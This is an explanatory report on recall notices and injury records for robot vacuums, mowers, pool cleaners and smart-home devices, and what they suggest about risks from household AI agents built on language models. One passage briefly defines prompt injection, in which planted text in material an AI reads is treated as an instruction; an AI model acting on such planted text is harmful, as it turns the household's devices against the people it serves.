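# What incident records from consumer autonomous devices imply for household AI agents

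## Autonomous devices and AI agents in the home

A consumer autonomous device is a household product that acts without a person directing each step. The best-known example is the robot vacuum. Its owner sets a schedule once, and the machine navigates around the furniture by itself, often with nobody at home. People have used such products in their houses and gardens for about two decades. Records of their failures appear in recall notices, hospital files, product tests, security disclosures, newspapers and court papers.

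A household AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a home, through connected appliances or a robot body. (A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, often with images, that can interpret requests and produce plans or commands.) These agents are too new to have much of an incident record, so the records of older autonomous devices are the obvious place to look for what might go wrong, especially in unusual surroundings, around children and animals, and with a family's private data. It is less clear how much of those records applies to AI agents.

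### Four families of device

Robot vacuums are by far the most common of the machines that move. The market-research firm IDC, in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), counted 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of them, or roughly 24 million, were vacuums. In Germany, a third of people now use one, up seven percentage points from 2024, according to a telephone survey of 1,159 people by the digital-industry association Bitkom, in *Smart Home* (2026). Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in the United States for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 13% of the 5,119 adults surveyed said they had a robot vacuum with AI features. This lower figure excludes owners of simpler machines and owners who don't know whether theirs has AI features.

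Robot mowers cut grass with small spinning blades. Older models stay on the lawn because the owner has laid a boundary wire around it. Newer ones need no wire and find their position with corrected satellite signals, cameras or lidar, which measures distances with a laser. IDC put wire-free shipments at 1.32 million units in 2025, or 66.2% of about two million robot mowers. Wire-free shipments nearly tripled in a year, while wired ones fell by a tenth. This matters when reading old incident records, because a mower that hurt someone in 2018 very probably had a wire around its lawn, while most mowers now on sale rely on software to stay within the boundary. *Smart Home 2026* (Rohleder, 2026), a set of slides on the Bitkom survey, reports that 11% of German households have a robot mower.

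Companion robots and toys talk, move and respond to a child or an older person, but data on their sales are poor. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), from the industry body the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that nearly 20.1 million consumer robots were sold in 2024. Robots for domestic tasks made up 97%, which leaves about 600,000 for everything else, and the IFR registered only 536 robots for care at home. Its survey covers robot suppliers, so it probably misses most talking toys.

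The fourth family, smart-home automation, consists of mostly stationary devices such as thermostats, lamps, locks, blinds, doorbells and plugs, which software controls by schedule, sensor reading or voice command. Bitkom found that 52% of Germans use such products, with an average of six applications per user. The figure is 44% for Wi-Fi plugs and 28% for heating controls, energy systems and meters. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 35% of adults have smart speakers, 18% have AI-equipped doorbells and 11% have AI-equipped thermostats.

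Calculating a failure rate requires dividing incidents by the number of devices or hours of use, and sales figures are an unreliable substitute for either. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the newest release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that consumer robot sales rose 37% to almost 34.2 million in 2025. That implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, five million more than the IFR had reported for that year. The figures differ because the sample of suppliers changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparing one report with another. Even a perfect sales count would not show how many machines still run or for how long each day.

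### One run of a robot vacuum

A device's chain of operation consists of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, together with the hardware, online service and data handling these steps rely on. A typical laser-guided vacuum uses all of them in a single cleaning run.

At ten in the morning, a robot vacuum backs off its dock to start a scheduled cleaning. A spinning laser on top measures the distance to walls and chair legs. Infrared sensors under the front edge shine light at the floor and measure how much comes back. A sprung bumper closes a switch when it touches something, and counters track how far the wheels turn. At this stage, the vacuum has only raw measurements.

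The software then interprets the sensor readings to estimate where the robot is and what is around it. It uses the wheel counts to estimate how far the robot has travelled, but wheels slip on carpet and the error grows, so it corrects the robot's position by matching each laser sweep against the map it has drawn so far. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping. If little infrared light returns from below, the software treats that as the end of the floor. Models with a camera also use an image classifier to label each obstacle from a fixed list, such as shoe or cable.

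The robot then decides what to do. A planner divides the free floor into strips and picks the next one to clean. A few rules override the planner, making the robot back away from a drop, turn after a bump, and return to its dock when the battery runs low.

The robot acts by setting the speeds of its two wheels. With left wheel speed *v*<sub>L</sub>, right wheel speed *v*<sub>R</sub> and a distance *d* between the wheels, it moves forward at (*v*<sub>L</sub> + *v*<sub>R</sub>)/2 and turns at (*v*<sub>R</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>)/*d*. It drives straight when the speeds are equal and spins on the spot when they are opposite. If the wheels are 23 centimetres apart and run in opposite directions at 10 centimetres a second, a quarter turn takes just under two seconds.

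A connected vacuum sends its map, a log of the run, any error codes and, on some models, pictures to the maker's servers. The owner's phone gets this data from the servers, and commands from the phone often reach the vacuum through them too. The maker can also use the connection for an over-the-air update, a software change sent through the internet, so the machine may behave differently from one month to the next. Dependence on the connection is the weakness owners notice most. Among smart-home users in the Bitkom survey who had suffered an outage in the past year, 85% blamed the internet connection and 22% a fault in the device. Only 6% blamed the cloud service or its servers, according to Rohleder's slides. These are the owners' own diagnoses, and a server failure can look much like a router failure to them.

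The pile of a black rug can absorb so much infrared light that the sensor reading falls below the threshold for a drop, and the robot backs away from solid floor. The rug is an edge environment, meaning surroundings the designers did not plan or test for. The planner and motors worked correctly, and the fault was in interpreting low light as a missing floor. The sensor could also be blamed, since a single brightness reading cannot distinguish a dark rug from a staircase. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because better software would fix an error of interpretation but could not recover a distinction the sensor never captured.

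### What a language model changes

A conventional robot vacuum accepts a few commands, such as start, stop, return to dock and clean the kitchen. With a household AI agent, the occupant can say "get the place ready for the baby's nap" and the agent works out the steps. Software gives the agent's language model the text of the request, a list of the home's appliances and their current states, and the commands each appliance accepts. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the software passes it to the appliance and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks the next step or stops. For the nap, it might lower the blinds, silence the doorbell and send the vacuum back to its dock.

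Each of those commands was on somebody's list, but the combination was not. If a home has the German average of six applications and each accepts five commands, a tester can try all 30 commands in an afternoon. But there are 27,000 ordered sequences of three commands and 24.3 million of five. Nearly all of them are harmless. However, unlocking the front door and switching off the hall camera are both ordinary commands, and a designer who tested each alone would learn nothing about the risk of doing both at three in the morning.

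A vacuum stores a floor plan, whereas a useful family assistant also learns tastes, routines and appointments. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) covers the October 2026 launch of Alexa+ in Japan, where Amazon presented an assistant that remembers preferences, runs the smart home and shops. In the demonstration, it put a rain jacket in the presenter's basket and took a request to book dinner for four. Gianmaria Visconti, an Amazon regional manager, stressed that voice opens the system to everyone in the house, with homework help for children and medicine checks for older people. This access is a real benefit, but it also means that people who could never have worked the app can now give orders.

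The two kinds of household AI agent that matter most in late 2026 are voice assistants rebuilt on language models and humanoids, which are robots with roughly human bodies. The prominent voice assistant is Amazon's Alexa+, which runs on speakers such as the new Echo Dot. Amazon (2026) announced that the Echo Dot's built-in hub connects to "thousands of compatible devices such as lights, locks, and thermostats". The prominent humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000 or, as Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, $499 a month.

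NEO only partly fits the definition. An operator in a virtual-reality headset steers it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). In teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the robot and sees through its cameras. During that time, the person does the interpreting and deciding. Humanoids are also still rare. The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size ones sold worldwide in 2025, intended for commercial and professional work.

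Assistants, by contrast, already act on a large scale. Mai Maruyama of Amazon Japan said at the launch that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in the past year, most of them presumably simple orders to the older version. If one in a million of those actions went wrong, there would be about 2,600 errors a year in Japan alone.

People would also let these machines do riskier work than sweeping. Of the Germans who could imagine having a humanoid at home, 60% told Bitkom they would let it cook, 58% would let it look after pets and 55% would use it to support people who need care. Enthusiasm for autonomy itself is weaker. Of all respondents, 24% want an AI that controls smart-home devices by itself, and 40% find handing over that control frightening.

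### Carrying a failure from one machine to another

A failure pattern is a type of failure that has the same cause in several products or incidents. Judging whether a pattern will recur in household AI agents requires identifying which link of the chain failed, then determining whether a language model fixes that link, weakens it or leaves it unchanged.

Incidents involving overheating batteries are easy to interpret because the cause and the fix are both in the hardware, even when an agent controls the device. A lithium-ion cell with an internal defect or a bad charging circuit gets hot, the heat speeds up reactions that release more heat, and the pack can catch fire. No request or plan is involved. The risk per charge is the same if the pack is in a vacuum that takes spoken orders, but an agent that sends the vacuum out three times a day will charge it more often, so there may be more fires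 per machine.

Misunderstood requests are a harder case. Suppose someone says "it's freezing in here, do something". An assistant that matches speech against stock phrases may well answer that it cannot help, whereas a language model can infer that the speaker wants warmth and turn up the thermostat. But suppose the flat next door has no smart thermostat, only a fan heater on a Wi-Fi plug, unused since spring and with washing draped over it. Given the same request and a plug labelled "heater", the model switches the plug on and creates a fire risk. The older assistant would have left the heater off because it did not recognise the request. A camera might reveal the washing, and Amazon now sells a speaker with one, though it advertises the camera for uses such as recognising a cereal box for reordering. Only trials with language models, or experience of them in homes, can show whether the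 failures they fix when interpreting requests outnumber the new accidents they cause.

The main objection to this approach is that narrow machines are a poor guide to general ones. The vacuum treated the rug as a staircase because it had only one brightness reading and a threshold. A language model with a photograph of the hall would very likely recognise the rug. If most old failures came from such simple sensing and rules, counting them reveals little about systems without those limits. The record may also understate some risks, because some dangers arise only with more intelligent machines. In prompt injection, for example, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the system treats that text as an instruction. This could not happen to a vacuum that does not read.

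The objection is right about interpreting and deciding, and the old incidents can only raise questions about those two links. It is much weaker for the rest of the chain. The new Echo Dot works the same kinds of lock and thermostat that households had before. IDC lists natural-language control among the ways AI is changing cleaning robots, so in many homes the language model will arrive inside a familiar machine from a familiar maker, with the same brushes, battery and servers. The occupants do not change either. Toddlers are no more predictable around a more capable speaker, and Bitkom found that 13% of smart-home users have devices in a child's room.

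The reply is weaker for humanoids, because vacuum incident records do not cover a hand that can lift a pan off a hob. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's tendon-driven hands, which have touch sensing and force control, and argues that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. The companies also change. 1X, which makes NEO, has no long history in people's homes, and iRobot, which makes the Roomba, has dropped out of IDC's global top five for vacuums. Research on humanoids fills only some of the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social questions. Records from older devices may therefore be more relevant to humanoids' security and handling of household data than the physical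 differences between the machines would suggest.

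## Recall notices

A recall is a public notice that a company is repairing, replacing, refunding or withdrawing a product because it is unsafe. Recall notices are the tidiest record of how consumer autonomous devices fail, because governments publish them in a fixed format and most American ones give the number of machines affected and the number of incidents the company knows about. But a failure appears in a notice only through a legal process, and some kinds of failure get through that process much more easily than others.

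### How a recall comes about

In the United States, the process usually starts with the company. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or may pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company unsure what its information means can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Whether a defect amounts to a substantial hazard depends on its pattern, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. Only injury to the public counts as harm, so a robot that gets lost, breaks a vase or leaks a floor plan does not meet the test.

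CPSC staff then assess the hazard and negotiate a remedy. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, though the agency can seek an order compelling one, and federal law bans the sale of a recalled product either way. Many companies use the Fast Track programme. If they are ready to start a recall within 20 working days of reporting, staff skip the preliminary decision on whether the product is defective. This gets dangerous goods out of homes sooner but leaves no official finding on what went wrong. If a seller does not agree to a recall, the agency can publish a warning on its own. It did this for an INSE cordless stick vacuum sold on Amazon, after 23 reports of igniting, melting, smoking or overheating.

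A typical notice, CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026), has fields for the hazard, remedy, date, number of units, incidents and injuries, places and dates of sale, price, manufacturer, importer, and model and serial numbers. The hazard field is a single sentence about a lithium-ion battery that can overheat, and the incident count comes from the company. No field covers the software version, what the machine was doing at the time or who was in the room. Assigning a notice to a link in the chain of operation therefore takes some interpretation, and in one case below, a second country's notice changes the assignment.

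The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, also requires businesses to report dangerous products to national authorities, which share alerts through Safety Gate. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) publishes recalls, reports on measures short of a recall, and alerts about whole categories of product, according to its *Product Recalls and Alerts*. British notices can grade the risk and name the regulation breached without giving the number of units sold or people injured.

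### Batteries, chargers and docking stations

Most of the notices for machines that move concern electrical hardware. STIHL, a maker of garden machinery, sold about 2,700 docking stations with its iMOW robot mowers between January 2017 and July 2022. The stations sit on lawns, but their circuit boards can short when moisture reaches them. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) lists eight reports of overheating, including two fires, and no injuries. STIHL offered a free repair at the owner's home.

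Cordless pool robots have a worse record. One maker, Aiper, has recalled two models. The Elite Pro's battery could overheat and short-circuit if the owner plugged in the charging cord without its adapter. CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* covers about 22,000 US units and lists 17 reports of overheating, one of which involved a minor burn to a fingertip. Aiper offered a free replacement, the Seagull Pro.

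Aiper then recalled the Seagull Pro, this time because the adapter itself could overheat. According to CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025), the company had sold about 32,660 in the United States and another 2,530 in Canada, and had received 19 reports of the machines melting, smoking or catching fire while charging. Five of the reports involved property damage, and none involved an injury. Owners received a third model, the Scuba S1. Someone who had followed the earlier recall may therefore have had their replacement recalled too.

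The Wybot recall of April 2026 covers about 5,000 S1 and Osprey 700 Max pool cleaners. Wybotics knew of ten that had overheated or caught fire, some while not charging. Nine damaged property, and nobody was hurt. The company replaces the machines for free. In Britain, OPSS's *Product Recall* for the Zodiac Freerider, another cordless pool cleaner, describes a fire risk from water that can get into the battery casing.

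Stationary smart-home equipment can fail in similar ways. *Over 320,000 security cameras recalled after fire, explosion reports* (Weaver, 2026) describes an American recall of outdoor cameras that had overheated, with some reports of minor burns. That recall involved several times as many units as all the robot battery and charging recalls described here combined.

The Husqvarna mower recall is harder to classify because the hazard description points to hardware as the failed link, but the main remedy was a software update. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard (Recall Alert)* (2022) covers about 1,400 mowers with lithium-ion batteries that can overheat. Husqvarna had received five reports of overheating, including two fires, with no injuries. It pushed the update to the machines, and only mowers with more than 1,200 charging cycles also got a new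 battery.

The British notice, as reproduced by Bromley Council, explains why software could help. It says the mower's charging pattern was "stressing" the batteries and degrading them unusually, which Husqvarna was correcting with two mandatory updates. A charging pattern sets when, how fast and how fully the cells charge, so it is quite possible that the batteries were sound and bad control software wore them out. Anyone sorting recalls from the American text would put this one under batteries and not consider the software. The British text also reports that all five mowers caught fire, whereas CPSC counted two fires among five overheatings. OPSS's *Product Recall* (2021) dates the British recall to October 2021, four months before the American notice.

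### The missing vacuums

Recalls of robot vacuums are rare for a product found in so many homes. No US recall of an indoor model is known, though the CPSC may have listed an older one under ordinary vacuums. The one well-documented recall covers a batch of batteries in vacuums sold by the electronics company Anker under its eufy brand.

Anker traced the fault to cells from the week of December 19, 2022 and estimated that 0.07% of the batch might smoke, melt or ignite. On its website, Anker called its response a "replacement program", but Health Canada treated the same battery exchange as a recall. Health Canada's *Battery Pack Within Certain eufy RoboVac X8 Hybrid Vacuums* covers up to 240 units, with no incidents in Canada by October 13, 2023. Someone counting recalls by name could easily miss the American programme, even though the remedy was the same.

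The fullest figures come from Japan, where companies must report every serious product accident and the government publishes the reports. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency and economy ministry (2025), in *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について*, counted 24 fires among 11,725 recalled eufy vacuums and spare batteries. The latest fire began while a vacuum was in use, and a smoke alarm alerted the household. According to Anker Japan, a supplier found soldering faults in cells that its rules required it to scrap. Instead, staff took some apart, judged them sound and reassembled them by hand, which left layers misaligned, so the cells could short internally. Anker also had to recall portable refrigerators containing the same batteries.

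Japan also publishes the share of units that the company has collected. Two years after the recall began, Anker had recovered or exchanged only 72.6%, leaving roughly 3,200 batteries unaccounted for. Fourteen of the 24 fires fall in accounting years that started more than seven months after the recall. Many owners will miss out on a remedy that requires them to read an email, find a 16-digit serial number and post a form.

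### Blades that would not stop

Two mower recalls concern sensing and stopping. A robot mower needs to detect that somebody has picked it up and stop its blades before fingers reach them. In its recall notice for the LawnBott, an Italian mower sold in America from 2006, CPSC (2008) warned that the blades kept turning after a person lifted the machine, and that a gap at the side was wide enough for a foot to pass the shield. Kyodo America, the importer, had sold about 530 and knew of one customer who had suffered minor cuts after lifting a mower. It offered a repair.

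The notice does not specify whether the LawnBott had no lift sensor, a slow one, or a working one with blades that took too long to slow down. The gap beside the shield is a simpler fault, because software could not have closed it.

Honda recalled Miimo robotic mowers from their owners because repeated bumps could jam the shaft on which the obstacle sensor was mounted, after which the mower might not detect what it had hit. OPSS's *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower* rates the risk as serious and mentions possible injury to "vulnerable people in the work area". It gives no number of units, reports or injuries. The listed serial numbers span about 16,500 machines, which is an upper limit on the size of the recall if Honda numbered its mowers consecutively.

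A stuck sensor is worse than a broken charger in that the owner may have no reason to suspect it. The mower still cuts grass and follows its boundary, so the fault only becomes apparent when the mower encounters an obstacle, which may be a child.

### A wave and a knob

The best example of a failure to interpret comes from a smoke alarm. Nest Labs designed its Nest Protect so that people could silence some alerts by waving an arm near it, and this feature was on by default. But people near a fire also move about and wave their arms. CPSC warned in *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) that activity near the device during a fire could delay the alarm.

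The hardware worked properly. The sensor registered movement, but the software misclassified it as a request to silence the alarm. The recall covered all roughly 440,000 units, although Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

AP's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014) reports that Nest had halted sales in April after recognising the problem. Nest also announced a software update that month, according to Phys.org's story of the same name, and the official notice followed on May 21. The update disabled the wave feature rather than improving its ability to distinguish a wave from panicked movement, and it reached only alarms that were connected to the internet and linked to a Nest account. CPSC told owners of other alarms to connect them immediately. The notice also lists a refund among the remedies.

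Samsung's electric ranges are ordinary cookers without such software, but people and pets switched them on by brushing against the front knobs. This is unintended activation, in which a device starts or carries out a command when nobody meant it to. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024) covers 1,120,905 units and over 300 reports since 2013. The ranges were involved in about 250 fires, at least 18 of which caused extensive damage. About 40 people were injured, eight of whom needed medical attention, and seven fires killed pets.

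Samsung's range recall belongs in this comparison, although a range is not a consumer autonomous device, because the appliance responded correctly to its controls. A burner turned on by mistake mostly just wastes electricity unless something like a cardboard box has been left on it, so CPSC advised owners to keep the top clear. Samsung supplied free locks or covers for the knobs and suggested that owners of Wi-Fi models turn on a phone alert for when a burner is on. The alert does not make the knob harder to turn, and it helps only if the owner sees it in time to act.

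The table sorts the recalls that have official figures by the link that failed. It includes the Honda recall because of its cause. Unit counts are for the country that issued the notice.

| Failed link | Product | Notice | Units | Reports | Injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, possibly deciding | Husqvarna mower batteries | CPSC, 2022 | 1,400 | 5 overheated, including 2 fires | None | Software update; new battery after 1,200 cycles |
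| Hardware | STIHL docking stations | CPSC, 2023 | 2,700 | 8 overheated, including 2 fires | None | Repair at home |
| Hardware | Aiper Elite Pro pool cleaners | CPSC, before 2025 | 22,000 | 17 overheated | 1 minor burn | Replacement |
| Hardware | Aiper Seagull Pro adapters | CPSC, 2025 | 32,660 | 19 melted, smoked or caught fire | None | Replacement |
| Hardware | Wybot pool-cleaner batteries | CPSC, 2026 | 5,000 | 10 overheated or caught fire | None | Replacement |
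| Hardware | eufy vacuum batteries, Canada | Health Canada, 2023 | Up to 240 | None | None | New battery |
| Hardware | eufy vacuum batteries, Japan | Consumer Affairs Agency, 2025 | 11,725 | 24 fires | None listed | Exchange |
| Sensing and stopping | LawnBott mowers | CPSC, 2008 | 530 | 1 | 1 minor laceration | Repair |
| Sensing | Honda Miimo mowers | OPSS | Not given | Not given | Not given | Recall from owners |
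| Interpreting | Nest Protect smoke alarms | CPSC, 2014 | 440,000 | None | None | Update disabling the feature; refund |
| Unintended activation | Samsung ranges | CPSC, 2024 | 1,120,905 | Over 300, with about 250 fires | About 40 | Knob locks or covers |

### Why 1 in 500 is a floor

American recall notices list both the number of incidents and the number of units, so readers can easily calculate an apparent failure rate. For the Wybot pool cleaners, 10 reports among about 5,000 units gives 0.2%.

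The true share of machines that overheated is probably higher. The ten cases are only those reported to the company before the notice came out, so they exclude later failures and any owner who threw away a half-melted robot and bought another brand without reporting it. The 5,000 also includes machines that broke for other reasons or never left the box, which had little or no chance to catch fire. If only one overheating in four led to a report, the rate would be 1 in 125. The true share could be lower only if some reports were false or duplicates, which seems unlikely to matter much because nine of the ten involved damaged property.

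Reports can also come from outside the country where the notice is issued. When CPSC published *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026), the maker of the stick vacuums had received two American reports of batteries overheating or failing to charge, and 65 from other countries. The American reports alone would have made the battery seem safer.

The Japanese bulletins on the eufy vacuums show how far an early count can fall short. In the September 2023 bulletin, three weeks after the recall began, the authorities had counted three fires among 9,588 units, or about 1 in 3,200. By the October 2024 bulletin, after Anker had added more units to the recall, the count was 20 among 11,725, or 1 in 590. By September 2025 it was 24, or 1 in 490, so the apparent rate had risen more than sixfold in two years. The latest rate is nearly three times Anker's estimate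 of 0.07%, though the comparison is rough because Anker's figure referred to a single batch and investigators had not settled the cause of every fire.

Even a complete count would not account for how long people had owned the cleaners. If Wybotics sold them at a steady pace between April 2023 and late 2024, the average one was a little over two years old at the recall, which gives about one report per 1,100 years of ownership. The 1 in 500 rate also comes from two models that were recalled because they kept overheating, so it is not an estimate of the risk from a typical pool robot, let alone a typical household robot.

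### Are batteries the main danger?

Seven of the eleven rows in the table involve batteries, chargers or docks, but the notices do not show that fire is the main danger from autonomous machines in the home, or that their sensing and judgement are largely fine.

The number of recall notices is a poor measure of harm. The seven electrical recalls cover about 76,000 units and list one injury, a burnt fingertip, while the knobs on Samsung's ranges account for about 40 injuries. This does not prove that knobs are more dangerous than batteries. The ranges were far more numerous and had up to eleven years in which injuries could occur, against two or three for most of the robots, and a single burnt fingertip is too little evidence for a comparison.

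Lithium-ion batteries also catch fire in products that make no decisions. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (2026), in *『夏バテ(夏のバッテリー)』にご注意を*, counted 2,140 accidents with lithium-ion products from 2021 to 2025. Power banks caused the most. The eufy fires would presumably have happened in any appliance with the same badly assembled cells. But a robot charges with nobody there, and its battery may be under a bed when it fails.

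The larger problem is selection, because a fire is easier to trace to a defect than a bad decision is. A fire leaves a burnt machine, often with a legible serial number, and a householder with good reason to complain. Investigators can cut open other batteries from the same batch and find the same fault, which fits the legal idea of a defect well. A mower that fails to recognise a crawling infant may work perfectly when an engineer tests it on an empty lawn, and it is identical to thousands of mowers that have not gone wrong. Legal reporting thresholds can add to the bias. In Japan, any fire counts as a serious accident, even one that only scorches a rug, but an injury generally counts only if it takes at least 30 days to heal, which would probably exclude a cut toe.

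Bad decisions are also the failures that a company can most easily correct without telling anyone. To replace a battery, it has to find the owners, which usually requires a public announcement. But an over-the-air update could change how a vacuum treats a small obstacle overnight, and the release notes could say "improved navigation" whether the old software had been scuffing skirting boards or running over fingers.

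It is unknown how often companies silently patch hazards without a recall, but the best-documented software repairs became part of official recalls. Nest disabled a feature and Husqvarna changed how its mowers charged. Nest's recall came before anyone had reported an incident. In the United States, the duty to report depends on the hazard and applies even when a company has found a cheap fix, so silently patching a serious danger would be a legal risk. The failures most likely to be patched without a recall are milder ones, such as a vacuum mistaking a dark rug for a staircase, and near misses that the company never recognised as dangerous.

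Failures of an online service usually don't lead to recalls, because a machine that loses its server rarely injures anyone. Pressefeuer's *Freiwilliges Austauschprogramm* describes an exchange offer from the German manufacturer Vorwerk to European owners of its Neato robot vacuums. Owners who had bought one in the previous three years and actively used its cloud functions could exchange it for a new Kobold VR7 for free. Vorwerk pointed out that the old machines could still be operated manually, and made the offer without accepting any legal obligation.

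## Injury reports from hospitals, police and animal rescuers

Recall notices leave out injuries from machines with no provable defect. Hospitals treat those injuries too, such as a foot cut by a mower that worked as designed, but the main injury statistics don't separate robots from ordinary machines. Most evidence of robots hurting people comes from single cases that reached the police, a rescue service or a campaign group. Most evidence of harm to animals comes from people who look after injured hedgehogs.

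### From a hospital visit to a national estimate

The largest record of product injuries is the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run since 1972. NEISS covers a sample of hospitals. CPSC groups hospitals by location and number of emergency patients, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws some from each group. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Follow-up Activities for Product-Related Injuries* describes the current sample, which dates from 2021. At the start of 2025, 77 of the sample's 100 hospitals were reporting, including all eight children's hospitals but only 31 of the 43 small hospitals.

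*Modernization or Misstep?* (Griffin, 2026), an article for the Consumer Federation of America, describes how hospitals record product injuries. Emergency staff note in the patient's record how the injury happened. A coordinator later reads all of that day's records, picks out the ones that qualify, and gives each a product code, the patient's age and other details, and a brief account of the accident. CPSC allows about 30 seconds to read a record and two minutes to code one. Coordinators read about 4.5 million records a year and report about 450,000 product injuries.

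Each reported case has a weight, the number of injuries nationwide that it stands for, and the national estimate is the sum of the weights. For 2024, CPSC had 1,617 lawn mower cases with weights adding up to 93,027, so the average case stood for about 58 injuries. A different sample of hospitals would have given a different total. CPSC expresses this uncertainty as a coefficient of variation, the standard error divided by the estimate, which was 0.12 for mowers. The 95% confidence interval is 93,027 ± 1.96 × 0.12 × 93,027, or roughly 71,000 to 115,000.

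These injuries are "associated with" a product but not necessarily caused by it, so tripping over a parked mower counts. NEISS covers only emergency departments, so it misses a cut toe treated by a family doctor. CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* describes a model that estimates medical visits outside emergency departments from ratios based on age, sex, diagnosis and the injured body part. If robot mowers tend to cause smaller cuts than ordinary mowers, as their small blades might suggest, emergency figures will miss a larger share of robot injuries.

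### Where the codes put a robot

CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) has an entry for robots, under which coders are to ignore industrial robots, file toy robots with dolls, and file all other robots under computers. But the entries for vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have no robot option, so a coder who looks up a robot vacuum under "vacuum" will reach a different code from one who looks under "robot".

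| Machine | Likely code | Other products under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 0115, vacuum cleaners | Ordinary, workshop and wet/dry vacuums |
| Robot mower | 1401, power lawn mowers, not specified | Any power mower whose type the record omits |
| Pool robot | 3262, swimming pool equipment | Pool ladders, railings and pumps |
| Toy robot | 1394, dolls, plush toys and action figures | Teddy bears |
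| Any of these except the toy, if the coder looks up "robot" | 0557, computers | Video games, wireless routers and USB cables |

The agency's later list of codes, CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023), has no separate code for robot vacuums or robot mowers either. CPSC introduced codes for powered scooters and for hoverboards in January 2020, but in 1983 it deleted a number of codes because few injuries were associated with the products. It is therefore difficult to justify a code for a new kind of machine, because the best argument for one is a record of injuries, and those injuries are hard to count without a code.

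CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* recommends searching the written accounts for anything the codes do not capture. Since 2019, an account can be 400 characters long, up from 142, which leaves room for a word like "robotic" or "Roomba". A search would give a minimum count, because the word appears only if the patient mentioned it, a nurse wrote it down and the coder kept it. A nurse may write only "cut foot on mower", since treating the cut doesn't depend on the type of mower.

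Falls are probably the robot injuries that records miss most easily. A low, dark robot vacuum that leaves its dock without warning is easy to trip over, especially for an older person. CPSC estimates that 3.1 million people went to emergency departments in 2024 with injuries involving stairs, ramps, landings and floors, and 45% of them were 65 or older. If a patient who tripped over a vacuum reports only having fallen in the hall, the record won't mention the vacuum.

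Smart-home equipment is even harder to find in these records. Under the manual, coders give a remote control switch the code of the product it controls. By the same logic, a burn from a heater that software had turned on through a smart plug would count as a heater injury. The code would identify the heater, even though the failure lay in the decision to turn it on.

### Two hundred injuries, three cases

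CPSC (2026) says the current system covers roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments. Suppose robot mowers had their own product code and sent 200 Americans to hospital each year. If each department were equally likely to be in the sample and the injuries were spread evenly, the system would record an average of about 2.8 cases a year (200 × 70/5,000).

Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Each would stand for about 71 injuries, so three would give an estimate of 214, which is close to the true number. But if the cases are independent, there is a 6% chance of recording none in a given year and a 7% chance of recording six or more. The estimate could therefore go from zero one year to more than 400 the next, with no change in the mowers or in how people used them.

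CPSC would not release an estimate of 200 robot mower injuries a year through its website, even if it were exactly right. It treats an estimate as unstable if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 cases, or has a coefficient of variation above 33%. Robot mowers would have to injure about 1,430 people a year, or 1.5% of all American mower injuries, for CPSC to expect 20 cases in its hospital sample.

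Pooling ten years of records would help, because 28 expected cases and an estimate of 2,000 would pass the first two tests and quite possibly the third. But those records would mix wired mowers with the newer wire-free ones.

The real sample is also more complicated than this, because hospitals of different sizes have different chances of selection. For example, a child's injury treated at one of the eight children's hospitals has a different weight from an adult's injury treated at a small rural hospital. This changes the expected number of cases, but not by enough to make an estimate based on three cases reliable.

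### The same gap in Odense

A Danish register is a useful comparison because it counts every patient who comes in, not a sample. *Skader som følge af haveulykker i akutmodtagelsen på Odense og Svendborg Sygehus* (2026), by Ulykkes Analyse Gruppen, part of Odense University Hospital, covers garden accidents recorded at two hospitals from January 2021 to early July 2026. The group counted 4,178 accidents, 15% of them serious. A lawnmower was involved in 123, and there is no category for robots.

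Staff could identify a specific tool in only 27.4% of the accidents. The group also merges any tool with fewer than ten accidents in a year into "other". The hospitals recorded 25 mower accidents in 2025, so robots would have had their own category only if they had accounted for at least 40% of them. In one of the register's examples, a person got a hand into a lawnmower while working and lost part of a finger. From the description, the machine could have been a robot that the person was cleaning or a petrol mower with a blocked chute.

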